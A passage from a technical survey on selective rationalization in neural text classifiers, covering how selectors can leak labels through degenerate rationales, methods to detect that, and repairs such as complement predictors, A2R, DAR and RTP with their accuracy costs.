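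A reader would soon notice that something was wrong with these rationales, so Zheng and colleagues change the rule to keep the three most positive words if the classifier outputs "positive" and the three most negative if it outputs "negative". For the invented film review, the reader might see "superb", "smiling" and "leads" after a positive output and "drags", "but" and "left" after a negative one. The rationales now look reasonable, but the classifier still makes the decision before the rule selects any words. A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the rule, and it would then look like any other selector.

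Zheng and colleagues conclude that people can't treat a rationale as an explanation unless they understand how the selector chose it. They compare a rationale to the numbers an image classifier computes just before its output. The output depends only on those numbers, but nobody considers them an explanation, because the network that produced them is a black box. Rationales are easier to read, but that doesn't show how the selector chose them.

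Their experiments test how well people can understand a trained selector. They trained two recurrent models on SST with five sentiment classes. HardKuma was 47.3% accurate and kept 24.9% of the words, while the 2016 method was 43.3% accurate and kept 23.1%. Bastings and colleagues reported 47.4% accuracy for a full-text network on this task, so HardKuma probably lost very little accuracy by using only the words it kept.

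They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym. BERT proposed 30 words that fitted the sentence, and the program accepted a word only if a dictionary of synonyms also listed it. Graduate students checked 100 of the new sentences and judged that 91 had kept their original sentiment. In all 91, the original rationale was still adequate.

Zheng and colleagues counted how often the rationale changed when a replacement left the model's prediction unchanged. It changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for the 2016 method, usually by one word. In one sentence, replacing "great" with "big" before "leaps of faith" was enough to change it. These results show that the selectors are sensitive to small changes, but not that they signal the label. A sentence often has several adequate rationales, and switching between them is not a mistake.

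The location of the changes is more troubling. For the 2016 method, 78.3% of them were at the replaced word, as one would expect, but for HardKuma only 29.6% were, and the others were often five or more words away. The changes were also spread across many sentences and all positions in a sentence, so Zheng and colleagues found no simple rule for when they occur. Since HardKuma was the more accurate model, they suggest that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but two models are too few to establish that.

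They also compared parts of speech. For the 2016 method, nouns made up 33.6% of the selected words but 42.7% of the changes, and verbs made up 16.6% and 30.2%. Adjectives made up 30.6% of the selected words but 20.6% of the changes, and adverbs made up 12.9% and 2.4%. Zheng and colleagues think adjectives and adverbs are more stable because they express most of the sentiment. That is plausible for adjectives, but adverbs had little chance to change, because the procedure never replaced them and most of this model's changes were at the replaced word.

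Finally, they showed graduate students who knew machine learning ten examples of a model's selections before and after a replacement. The students then looked at 20 new pairs of sentences and chose which of two sets of highlights was the model's. Together they got 45 of 80 answers right, where guessing would give about 40. The study was small and tested only whether people could predict the model's selections. Someone who can't do that might still learn something from the words the model picks.

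The arguments refute the idea that a model is interpretable because its predictor sees only the rationale. This idea is a claim about what the design guarantees, so a constructed example is enough to refute it. The experiments are weaker evidence than the constructed examples, because they show that two small selectors are hard to predict but not that either used a code.

The narrower guarantee still holds, so changing a dropped word can't change the label if the selector keeps the same words in the same positions. The restriction also makes leakage easier to investigate, because any code has to pass through the selected words and their positions, all of which an investigator can record, alter, or give to another reader.

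Zheng and colleagues want the model to select before predicting, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg propose the reverse. Zheng and colleagues object that a model trained on whole texts may behave arbitrarily when words are missing. Jacovi and Goldberg partly avoid this problem by also training their predictor on texts with randomly chosen highlights.

### Links that the selector creates by itself

The punctuation example assumed a selector that already classifies well. Liu and colleagues show how a code could develop without one, even when the punctuation is unrelated to the label. Suppose all 1,000 film reviews contain a full stop, and half of them are positive. An untrained selector happens to keep the full stop in 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones, and selects other words in the rest. Among the rationales with a full stop, 60% are now positive, so the predictor starts to treat it as a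 weak positive sign. This rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews and avoiding them in negative ones, so the 60% share grows.

They argue that it is a mistake to treat the pairs of rationales and labels as a fair sample from the data, because the pairs depend on the selector g that produced them. For example, P(positive | ".") is 0.5 in the dataset, but P(positive | ".", g) can take any value. Earlier work on misleading correlations looked for them in the dataset, so its methods don't address correlations that the selector adds.

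To demonstrate the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a selector on beer reviews labelled for aroma, using only the usual targets for length and for keeping words together. Without feedback from the predictor, it selected an essentially random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues take the difference to mean that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

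The evidence is weaker than it looks. The high accuracy didn't carry over well to the validation reviews, so much of it was probably memorisation of fragments seen in training. A selector that receives no information about the labels also gets no training signal to develop a code. The 58% may underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because a full-text predictor wasn't trained on such input. The experiment does show how easily a predictor fits fragments with little evidence in them. When this happens, a selector that does get feedback could reinforce an accidental link.

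Their inspection method tests the real model with a third network, the attacker, which also selects words from each review but is trained to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can easily do this by selecting the full stop from a negative review, but if the predictor responds to words like "superb", the attack is harder because few negative reviews contain them. On the three beer datasets, the attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary model.

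Liu and colleagues then also used the attacker in training. The predictor had to give both labels a probability of 0.5 for any words the attacker selected, while still learning the correct labels from the selector's rationales. This reduced the attacker's success rate to about 50%, the same as random guessing.

An attack can succeed even when the predictor has learned something meaningful. Negative reviews often contain real praise, and a beer review may praise the smell but criticise the taste. Liu and colleagues show that training against the attacker shouldn't stop the predictor from recognising such praise. If a positive phrase occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it is positive settles at 1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂). This is 0.75 if the phrase is equally common in both, and about 0.88 if it occurs in 90% of positive and 30% of negative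 reviews. This supports the training method, but someone who uses the attacker only for inspection still has to read the words it selected.

The table gives the results for recurrent models that keep about 10% of the text. Rationale F1 is multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard model | Rationale F1, standard model | Accuracy, with attacker | Rationale F1, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
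| Beer, appearance | 79.7 | 48.8 | 82.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 82.9 | 63.7 | 86.3 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 84.7 | 58.7 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Hotels, location | 97.5 | 47.1 | 97.5 | 51.7 |
| Hotels, service | 97.5 | 33.5 | 97.0 | 47.1 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 96.0 | 31.6 | 96.5 | 36.4 |

The hotel results show that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of rationales. On reviews labelled for service, the two models' accuracies differ by half a point, or one review out of 200, but the attacker's version agrees with human highlights much better. Choosing the model with the higher accuracy, 97.5%, would have meant choosing the worse rationales. The beer accuracies are harder to interpret because 923 of the 936 appearance reviews with human highlights are positive. All the text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

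### Checks on a trained model

The easiest check is to give the rationale to a predictor trained separately on full texts. This predictor has never seen the selector's output, so it can't have learned a code from it. In the punctuation example, it would be right about half the time, compared with 90% for the model's own predictor. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) uses the difference between the two accuracies to measure leakage.

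Holvoet tested for degenerate rationales on FEVER, where a reader needs to see the claim to judge whether a passage supports it. BERT had a validation accuracy of 0.53 when trained on the passages alone, against 0.93 with the claims. Holvoet then trained Paranjape and colleagues' model to select words instead of sentences, with an extra penalty for keeping any word of the claim. With 10% of the text and none of the claim, the model still reached 0.82, while the full-text predictor scored 0.49 on the same rationales. The selector had read the claim, so it must have encoded its own prediction in the words it selected.

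One claim in the data is that Papua comprised all of Indonesian New Guinea and was cultured. Its rationale consisted of "papua" six times, "guinea" twice, "indonesia", "indonesian" and two separator marks, and the model correctly output "supports". A model trained without the extra penalty kept most of the claim in its rationale but got the label wrong. Holvoet could not work out how the repetitive rationales encoded the label.

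Some models also leaked without the penalty. A few kept only 2 to 4% of the claim and still had a validation accuracy of 0.85 or 0.86. The section on pretrained models discusses how often this happens with BERT.

The full-text predictor can wrongly flag a rationale as degenerate, because it may misclassify fragments even when they contain good evidence. Training a new predictor on the rationales doesn't help, since it can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a predictor trained on randomly chosen parts of each input. This training gets it used to missing words but can't teach it a code, because the random choice doesn't depend on the label. However, they keep each feature with a probability of one half, so training would almost never cut a 145-word review to the 14 words of a typical rationale.

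Both versions miss a code made of sensible words. Any predictor could get the label from the three most positive words in Zheng and colleagues' example, or from "nice" in the book-holder review. Both also miss flaws that the two predictors share. If the second predictor has learned from full texts that "Iran" suggests a negative review, it will use "Iran" as evidence too. The difference in accuracy is also small when the model itself is poor. On MultiRC, Holvoet's model without any of the question or answer had a validation accuracy of 0.60 with 40% of the text, and the full-text predictor had 0.52 on its rationales.

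A second check runs a predictor on the discarded words. If the rationale contains the evidence, the predictor should do poorly on them. In the punctuation example, the discarded text is the whole review minus one mark, so a predictor would do about as well on it as on the full text, which shows that the rationale is degenerate. Yu and colleagues built this check into training with a third network, described in the next section.

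Zheng and colleagues show how a model with a degenerate rationale can pass a test that checks the discarded text for useful evidence. The selector keeps all the real evidence and adds a code of one or two words at the start, and the predictor uses only the code. Nothing useful remains in the discarded text, and the longer rationale looks more convincing than the code alone. A model that keeps the whole text also passes. A model that relies on real evidence can fail because reviewers repeat themselves, so a short rationale may be good evidence and still leave plenty of other evidence in the discarded text.

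People can also try to predict the label from the rationale, as in the evaluation of FRESH. Nobody can guess the sentiment of a review from a full stop, so this test exposes any code that has no meaning for people. It can't show that the predictor relied on the same meaning as people did. People would do well with just the three strongest words, or with a full set of evidence plus a code. They can also do poorly for reasons unrelated to leakage. Shen and colleagues' readers, for example, did no better with rationales containing 10% of the text than with random words. The test therefore needs a comparison with random selections of the same length.

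Counting the kinds of words in the rationales is quick and needs no further training. One can compare the shares of nouns, adjectives and punctuation marks in the rationales with those in the full texts, and then compare the rationales for each predicted label. If commas appear in 90% of the rationales for "negative" and 10% of those for "positive", but equally often in the full reviews for both labels, the selector is probably using them as a signal. Holvoet noticed that the models trained to avoid the claim selected more nouns and numbers and rarely selected verbs, which is strange for a task about whether a statement is true.

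Counts miss codes based on position, on the number of selected words, or on particular words within a category. A classifier that sees only the mask, like Jacovi and Goldberg's, can detect the first two. Counts can also mislead when a difference was already present in the full text. For example, angry reviewers may use more exclamation marks, and a selector that keeps them is keeping a real clue. Comparing the rationales with the full text helps identify such cases.

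The last check is overlap with human highlights, usually measured as rationale F1. It needs annotated data, but only for the test set. A rationale consisting of a single full stop would score close to zero. But the length of the rationale limits the score. Human highlights cover 18.5% of the beer reviews about appearance, so a perfect selector that keeps 10% can't score much above 0.7. The highlights may also be incomplete, so a model that finds different evidence loses points.

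High overlap with human highlights shows that a rationale is plausible, but doesn't show that the predictor used the rationale's meaning. A selector could add a code for the label to real evidence and lose only a little precision. A selector trained to imitate human highlighters, as in the "Iran" example, would score well regardless of what it based its choice on.

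## Repairing degenerate rationales and the effect on accuracy

Repairing a degenerate rationale can raise or lower accuracy. Some selectors and predictors settle on a code that works on the training texts but fails on new ones, and replacing it with real evidence raises test accuracy. Other codes also work on new texts, so removing them lowers accuracy. The first four repairs described here change how the networks learn but still give the predictor only the selected words. An alternative lets the classifier read the whole text.

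### A third network for the discarded words

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the check on discarded words becomes part of the training. Yu and colleagues add a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector dropped. The selector then minimises

L(kept) + λ max(0, L(kept) − L(dropped) + h) + penalties for length and scattering,

where L(kept) is the predictor's loss on the rationale and L(dropped) is the complement predictor's loss on the rest. The middle term is zero if the discarded words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by a margin of at least h.

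In the punctuation example, the full stop or comma gives the predictor a loss of 0.47 bits. The rest of the review still contains all the evidence, so the complement predictor's loss is also 0.47. With h = 0.3 and λ = 1, the middle term adds the whole margin to the selector's loss, for a total of 0.77. Keeping words such as "superb" and "smiling" gives the predictor a loss of 0.61. If the leftover words are then nearly useless, with a loss of 0.95, the middle term is zero and the total stays at 0.61. Training now favours the real evidence, although the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

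Yu and colleagues prove that a short rationale minimises this loss if it is as informative as the full text and leaves little evidence in the unselected text. The proof assumes ideal predictors, and it doesn't rule out Zheng and colleagues' selector, which adds a code to the real evidence.

In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, the repair raised accuracy. They trained the 2016 method on beer reviews about appearance and found that it often kept colour words. From a review of a beer with a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept only "dark-brown/black color". They suspect that the selector had divided the colours into a positive and a negative group. The 2016 method was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for the full-text model. Yu and colleagues' own model kept "huge tan" and "thick lacing" and reached 80.4%.

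They also tested a selector that makes leakage easier. A classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector takes this label as an extra input, so it can encode the label in the words it selects. The table compares four versions, all with recurrent networks. Precision is the share of selected words that people had also marked.

| Model | Accuracy, whole reviews, 10% kept | Precision, whole reviews | Accuracy, appearance sentences only | Accuracy of a predictor on the discarded words |
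|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.59 | – | 87.1 | 51.3 |
| 2016 method | 82.05 | 86.14 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| 2016 method, third network | 83.45 | 86.54 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector given the predicted label | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Selector given the label, third network | 86.16 | 85.67 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Giving the selector the predicted label almost removes the loss of accuracy. But on the appearance sentences, the discarded words then predict the label 85.8% of the time, so the rationales leave out most of the evidence. Adding the third network restores the precision but lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on whole reviews and 1.7 on the appearance sentences. Accuracy is then 1.4 and 1.8 points lower than with the full text. These gaps are a better estimate of the accuracy lost by using a real rationale than the gaps of half a point or less without the third network.

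The third network leaves less evidence in the discarded words, but they still predict the label far better than chance. Two people who saw only those words said they couldn't tell the sentiment in 54.0% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the 2016 method.

The third network recovered some of the lost accuracy on two harder tasks. On AskUbuntu, adding it to the 2016 method raised mean average precision from 43.64 to 48.58 with 20% of the words, compared with 51.55 for the full text. On a task with 19 possible relations between two marked words, it raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.0%, compared with 77.8% for the full text.

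### Interlocking and soft attention

The same four researchers later studied interlocking, in which the predictor adapts to the selector's early bad choices and so discourages better ones. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), they use a two-sentence text from which the selector must keep one sentence. The first is more informative. The table gives example losses for a predictor that has specialised in one sentence or the other.

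| | Predictor specialised in sentence 1 | Predictor specialised in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But if both networks have settled on the second sentence, the loss is 2. Changing only the selector would raise it to 10, and changing only the predictor would raise it to 20.

Suppose the selector keeps the first sentence with probability π. The first predictor's expected loss is then 20 − 19π, and the second's is 2 + 8π. The lower of the two losses is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and falls to 1 at π = 1. If the selector starts at π = 0.5, the second predictor has the lower loss. Minimizing that loss pushes π towards 0, where the loss is 2, instead of towards 1, where it would be 1.

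Yu and colleagues prove that this shape is general. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in π, because it is a weighted average of the losses for the two sentences. The loss of the best predictor at each π is the lowest of these lines, so it is concave (it can only be straight or bend downwards). Gradient descent therefore tends to end at one of the extremes, and the nearest may be the wrong one.

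A soft-attention predictor receives both sentences with weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Under certain assumptions its loss curve is convex, so it has no hump and any low point is the lowest. But both sentences are informative, so the lowest point usually gives each some weight, and neither is excluded.

Their method, A2R (attention-to-rationale), trains both kinds of predictor. The selector produces one set of weights. The attention predictor reads the full text with those weights, and the rationale predictor reads only the highest-weighted words, up to a fixed share. The training goals are

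- for the rationale predictor: L(rationale) + λ JS
- for the selector and the attention predictor: L(attention) + λ JS

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two predictors output the same probabilities and grows as they disagree. The selector gets its gradient through the attention predictor, which responds to every word, and the JS term keeps the two predictors close. At test time the program discards the attention predictor, so the label depends only on the words in the rationale.

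To create interlocking on purpose, Yu and colleagues pretrained the rationale predictor on the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained the whole model to judge aroma or palate. After 20 epochs of pretraining, the 2016 method was 76.8% accurate on aroma with a rationale F1 of 11.0, while A2R was 80.0% accurate with an F1 of 46.3. On palate, both methods failed, with a rationale F1 of 0.6. A version with λ = 0 also failed on palate, so interlocking may not have been the cause. Yu and colleagues suspect that the pretrained predictor's gradients had become too small to correct it.

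In another test, a comma or full stop was added to the start of every review, and the choice of mark matched the label 80% of the time. When predicting aroma, the 2016 method then kept the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews. Its rationale F1 was 3.4, but it was 83.3% accurate, compared with 84.2% on the normal reviews. A2R was 85.8% accurate, with an F1 of 53.2.

On the normal reviews, A2R was 0.2 to 0.7 points more accurate than the 2016 method on each of the three aspects. Its rationale F1 was about the same on appearance (72.9 against 72.8) but higher on aroma (70.0 against 65.9) and palate (58.0 against 51.0). Interlocking can therefore make the rationales worse with hardly any effect on accuracy. The comparison includes only rationale models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy A2R loses compared with a model that reads the full text.

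*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that A2R isn't guaranteed to avoid interlocking and that λ needs tuning, though Yu and colleagues report that values from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue that the earlier repairs reduce interlocking but don't eliminate it. They train the selector and predictor separately, as FRESH does, but use a genetic search, which keeps a pool of candidate models, varies the better ones and discards the rest. This search can escape local optima where gradient descent would get stuck. They report better results than several competitors on one artificial and one real benchmark.

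### One encoder for both networks

The predictor has an easier task than the selector and tends to learn faster. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rates of the two networks in the 2016 method. The rationales were best when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's, but finding the right ratio takes careful tuning.

Folded rationalization (FR) makes the two networks share one encoder, the part that turns words into vectors. The encoder first processes the full text, and a small layer on top selects the words to keep. The same encoder then processes only those words, and a second small layer outputs the label. The training loss is the usual one, with penalties for departing from the target length and for scattering. Although the predictor shares the encoder's weights, it receives no vectors computed from the full text, so the guarantee still holds.

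Liu and colleagues argue that sharing an encoder shouldn't reduce accuracy, because both networks need to extract the same meaning from the text. They also argue that it prevents the selector from using meaningless words as a code for the label. Adding an uninformative word to a text shouldn't change which other words the selector keeps, and from this they derive that the encoder must ignore such words. The predictor then couldn't distinguish two rationales made only of uninformative words, so it couldn't give them different labels.

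One step in the proof is doubtful. An unchanged selection score doesn't imply that the encoder's vector for a word is unchanged, because the selection layer turns each vector into a single number and many vectors give the same number. The argument makes it plausible that a shared encoder discourages codes, but doesn't prove that it prevents them. It also doesn't cover codes made of informative words.

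In one example, a beer review says of the smell that "stale cereal grains dominate". The 2016 method selects only a hyphen as its rationale and predicts the correct label, negative, while FR selects the passage about cereal grains. FR's rationale F1 was up to 10.3% higher than earlier methods'.

### Alignment with a frozen full-text model

A predictor that has adapted to degenerate rationales may fail on ordinary text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, trained the 2016 method on hotel reviews and then tested its predictor on the full reviews. The predictor had done well on the rationales, but it labelled every full review negative for cleanliness and recognised only 1% of the positive reviews for service.

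Their repair, DAR (discriminatively aligned rationalization), first trains a classifier on full texts and then freezes it. The selector and predictor train together on

L(predictor on rationale) + L(frozen classifier on rationale) + penalties for length and scattering.

Like the full-text predictor in the leakage check, the frozen classifier can't learn a code from the selector. In the punctuation example, its loss would be about 1 bit, so the total loss would be 1.47. If both models had a loss of 0.61 on "superb" and "smiling", the total would be 1.22. A2R's extra predictor trains alongside the other models, so it can degenerate with them. At test time, DAR uses only its selector and predictor.

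DAR raised accuracy when the predictor started from poor pretraining. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 20 epochs of pretraining on the first sentence, DAR was 82.6% accurate on palate, with a rationale F1 of 59.8. The 2016 method had scored 75.6% and A2R 76.7%, each with an F1 of 0.6, but those two results come from the A2R paper, where the models select whole sentences, while DAR selects words.

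DAR lowered accuracy when the selector had already been trained to signal the label through the words it kept. Liu and colleagues pretrained the selector to keep the first word of a review if the palate rating was positive and drop it otherwise. They stopped the pretraining at different points, so this signal matched the rating about 63% of the time in the weakest version and 75.5% in the strongest.

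| Accuracy of the code before joint training | Accuracy, 2016 method | Rationale F1, 2016 method | Accuracy, DAR | Rationale F1, DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 83.1 | 55.7 |
| 67–68% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 82.9 | 53.6 |
| 70–71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 79.1 | 51.2 |
| 75.5% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 78.6 | 49.7 |

With the strongest code, the 2016 method was 9 points more accurate than DAR, although its rationales barely overlapped with the human highlights. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because 785 of the 805 test reviews for palate are positive. A model that always output "positive" would be 97.5% accurate, so the accuracies mostly measure how often each model calls a review positive.

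Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off, without any deliberate sabotage, when they replaced the recurrent networks with BERT. On beer appearance, the 2016 method was 92.1% accurate with a rationale F1 of 20.5, and DAR was 89.9% accurate with an F1 of 72.8. Losing 2.2 points of accuracy is a small sacrifice for rationales that contain the evidence, but this test set is as lopsided as the one for palate, and each figure comes from a single random seed.

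DAR also has the same limitations as that leakage check, because the frozen classifier can't detect a code made of sensible words or a misleading clue that the classifier itself learned from the full texts.

### The repairs on a harder task

Most of these results come from beer and hotel reviews, where a sentence or two is enough to determine the label. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) compared several methods with a standard full-text classifier on Movies and on INAS, the set of 954 invasion biology papers. All the models used BERT for Movies and PubMedBERT, a version pretrained on biomedical text, for INAS. The table gives the classification F1 and the gap to the standard classifier in points.

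| Model | INAS | Loss | Movies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, full text | .776 | – | .965 | – |
| Selector and predictor (2016 method) | .753 | 2.3 | .930 | 3.5 |
| With a complement predictor | .703 | 7.3 | .955 | 1.0 |
| A2R | .654 | 12.2 | .955 | 1.0 |
| A2R with added noise | .618 | 15.8 | .950 | 1.5 |

On Movies, the repairs cut the loss from 3.5 points to between 1.0 and 1.5. On INAS, the repairs increased the loss, and the most elaborate method did worst. One possible reason is that a paper can address several hypotheses while these models select only one rationale for all of them. Another is that three networks are harder to train than two on fewer than a thousand papers. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

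The differences on Movies are too small to rank the repairs. A2R and its noisy version differ by one review, and the repaired models are two or three reviews behind the standard classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß give one score per model, with no spread across random seeds, and say that results on INAS vary a lot between training runs. This variation could explain the 2016 method's loss of 2.3 points on INAS, but it is less likely to explain losses of 12 and 16 points unless training failed outright.

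The INAS losses are also evidence only about these particular implementations, and the methods may be able to do better. Brinner and Zarrieß wrote their own BERT versions of the two-network and three-network models, because the originals used recurrent networks. For A2R and its noisy version they used another group's code. They chose the final version of each model by combining its classification score with its agreement with human highlights, so they may have passed over a version that classified better in favor of one with better highlights.

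### Fitting the rationale to a full-text classifier

Brinner and Zarrieß's rationalized transformer predictor (RTP) scored .777 on INAS and .975 on Movies. Both scores are slightly above the standard classifier's, but Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the gains to variation between runs, and on Movies the difference is two reviews. These results are best read as showing no measurable loss of accuracy.

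RTP is one network that reads the whole text and, in a single pass, outputs the probability of each label. For each label it also outputs a mask, which gives every word a number between 0 and 1. Each word can raise the mask values of its neighbours, which favours phrases over scattered words. The label output trains on full texts, as in an ordinary text classifier.

To train the mask for the correct label, the program builds two altered texts. In the first, a word with a mask value of 0.9 keeps 90% of its vector and takes the other 10% from a blank filler. In the second the weights are reversed, so the same word keeps 10%. Both texts go back through the network. The loss is

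L(full text) + L(first altered text) + max(0, p − α) + penalties on the mask,

where p is the probability of the correct label given the second text, and α is a small threshold. The mask improves if the words it keeps lead to the correct label and the rest don't. This is the three-network idea with one network in all three roles.

The altered texts train only the masks, so the network doesn't learn to classify fragments. The rationale adapts to a classifier that doesn't depend on it, which removes interlocking. Because the label isn't predicted through the mask, training also doesn't push the selector to encode the label in its choice of words. The masks and labels share weights, so training the masks could still have affected classification, but there is no sign of this in the scores.

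RTP avoids the accuracy cost because its classifier reads every word, so its rationales aren't faithful by construction. A highlighted sentence might have little to do with the label. Whether it does is something to measure, and Brinner and Zarrieß use sufficiency and comprehensiveness for this. For a text x and its highest-scoring k% of words,

sufficiency = p(x) − p(only those words),

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without those words),

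where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They average both over 19 values of k, from 5 to 95. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 from a whole review, 0.90 from the top 20% of its words and 0.30 from the other 80%. At k = 20, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.65, which are both good scores. Sufficiency is negative if the selected words make the model more confident than the whole text does.

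The table compares RTP with the rationale models and with Shapley value sampling, which explains the standard classifier after the fact. Shapley value sampling adds the words of a text in many random orders and scores each word by its average effect on the prediction.

| Method | INAS, sufficiency (low is good) | INAS, comprehensiveness (high is good) | Movies, sufficiency | Movies, comprehensiveness |
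|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | .194 | .191 | .227 | .238 |
| Shapley value sampling | −.012 | .587 | −.029 | .827 |
| 2016 method | −.052 | .367 | −.024 | .210 |
| With a complement predictor | .017 | .472 | .003 | .354 |
| A2R | .128 | .338 | .109 | .320 |
| RTP | .088 | .697 | −.029 | .851 |

RTP has the best comprehensiveness on both datasets and ties for the best sufficiency on Movies. On INAS its sufficiency is worse than that of the 2016 method. Brinner and Zarrieß explain that selecting a few strong words from across the text scores best on sufficiency, but RTP has to choose longer passages. RTP also needs only one pass per rationale, while Shapley value sampling needs hundreds.

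RTP's training loss rewards nearly the same two quantities that these scores measure, so its good scores are partly a result of training for the test. The scores also depend on how a classifier trained on full texts behaves when most of the words are missing. Select-then-predict models have the opposite problem, because their predictors train on fragments but the test compares their predictions on fragments with those on the full text. On Movies, the 2016 method's comprehensiveness is worse than that of random words, even though its predictor certainly used the rationale.

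Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, had already made faithfulness a training goal, to avoid the accuracy cost of select-then-predict models. In UNIREX, a classifier reads the whole text and a second model, the extractor, scores the words. The two models train on

L(task) + a L(faithfulness) + b L(plausibility),

where a and b set the weight of each goal. The faithfulness loss combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the plausibility loss rewards agreement with human highlights.

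Unlike RTP, UNIREX uses the faithfulness loss to change the classifier, which learns to give the right label from the selected words and to become unsure without them. This may make the rationales more faithful by making the model rely on the selected words, or it could teach the model how to respond to texts with words removed without changing how it uses full texts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the added losses can affect accuracy. On SST, Movies, CoS-E, MultiRC and e-SNLI, their best version beat the strongest baselines by an average of 32.9% on a score that combines accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility. That score can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls, so this result doesn't show that UNIREX preserves accuracy.

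### A guarantee or a measurement

The argument for select-then-predict models is that they offer what Yu and colleagues call "certification of exclusion", the certainty that words outside the rationale contributed nothing to the prediction. This certainty covers only the predictor, but it holds for every text, including texts unlike any in the test set. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are averaged over many texts, so a classifier with excellent scores can still have relied on an unhighlighted word in a particular case.

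Suppose a company uses a classifier to decide which complaint letters deserve compensation, and a customer suspects that her surname counted against her. With RTP, a rationale that omits the surname doesn't show whether she is right. With a select-then-predict model, the omission shows that the predictor never received the surname, though the surname might still have affected which sentences the selector kept. Deleting the surname and rerunning the model tests her suspicion with either design. The guarantee that the predictor never received the omitted words is most useful when nobody knows which word to suspect, because it covers all of them at once.

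The argument for measurement is that the guarantee can lower accuracy a lot while improving the highlights only slightly. On INAS, Brinner and Zarrieß compared each model's highest-scoring words with the human highlights, taking as many words as people had marked. Random words had an F1 of .222, the 2016 method .270, the three-network model .286, A2R .264 and RTP .416. Users of the three guaranteed models would get labels that are 2 to 12 points less accurate and highlights only a little better than random ones. RTP's advantage on this measure is partly due to its separate rationale for each label, which the other three can't produce.

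The guarantee reduces accuracy much less on Movies, where the three-network model is one point (two reviews in 200) less accurate than the standard classifier. Its highlights score .465 for agreement with people's, compared with .544 for RTP's and .312 for random words. On a task like this, the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy to anyone who must show what the predictor did not read. For INAS-like tasks, RTP is the better choice unless excluding text is a strict requirement.

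## Whether pretrained language models shrink the cost

The accuracy cost of a rationale model is the gap between its score and the score of a full-text model with the same backbone. A pretrained backbone can raise the rationale model's score without narrowing this gap. With 20% of each SST sentence, FRESH on BERT scored 1 point higher than SPECTRA on a recurrent network. But FRESH scored 9 points below its full-text baseline, while SPECTRA scored only 3 points below its own, because BERT had raised the full-text score by 7 points.

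### Recurrent networks and BERT on the same datasets

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) ran HardKuma on a recurrent network and FRESH on BERT, and compared each with a full-text model that used the same backbone. FRESH used scaled attention, which multiplies each word's attention weight by its gradient. Three of the six datasets have two labels: SST, IMDB and Yelp (mostly restaurant reviews). The other three are Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, labeled negative, neutral or positive. The table gives macro F1 multiplied by 100, averaged over five random seeds.

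| Dataset | Recurrent, full text | HardKuma (share kept) | Loss | BERT, full text | FRESH (share kept) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.7 | 77.6 (57%) | 4.1 | 90.1 | 87.7 (20%) | 2.4 |
| IMDB | 87.4 | 82.0 (2%) | 5.4 | 91.1 | 87.9 (2%) | 3.2 |
| Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 (7%) | 3.6 | 96.9 | 94.0 (10%) | 2.9 |
| Amazon, music | 67.6 | 66.8 (18%) | 0.8 | 70.6 | 66.1 (20%) | 4.5 |
| Amazon, pantry | 67.9 | 66.6 (19%) | 1.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 (20%) | 2.9 |
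| Amazon, instruments | 67.2 | 66.7 (19%) | 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.8 (20%) | 1.7 |

FRESH on BERT scores higher than HardKuma on five of the six datasets, by up to 10 points on SST. It is 0.7 points behind on the music reviews, although Chrysostomou and Aletras write that it scores higher in every case. The accuracy cost is smaller with BERT on the first three datasets but larger on the Amazon ones. The average cost is almost the same, at 2.6 points for HardKuma and 2.9 for FRESH.

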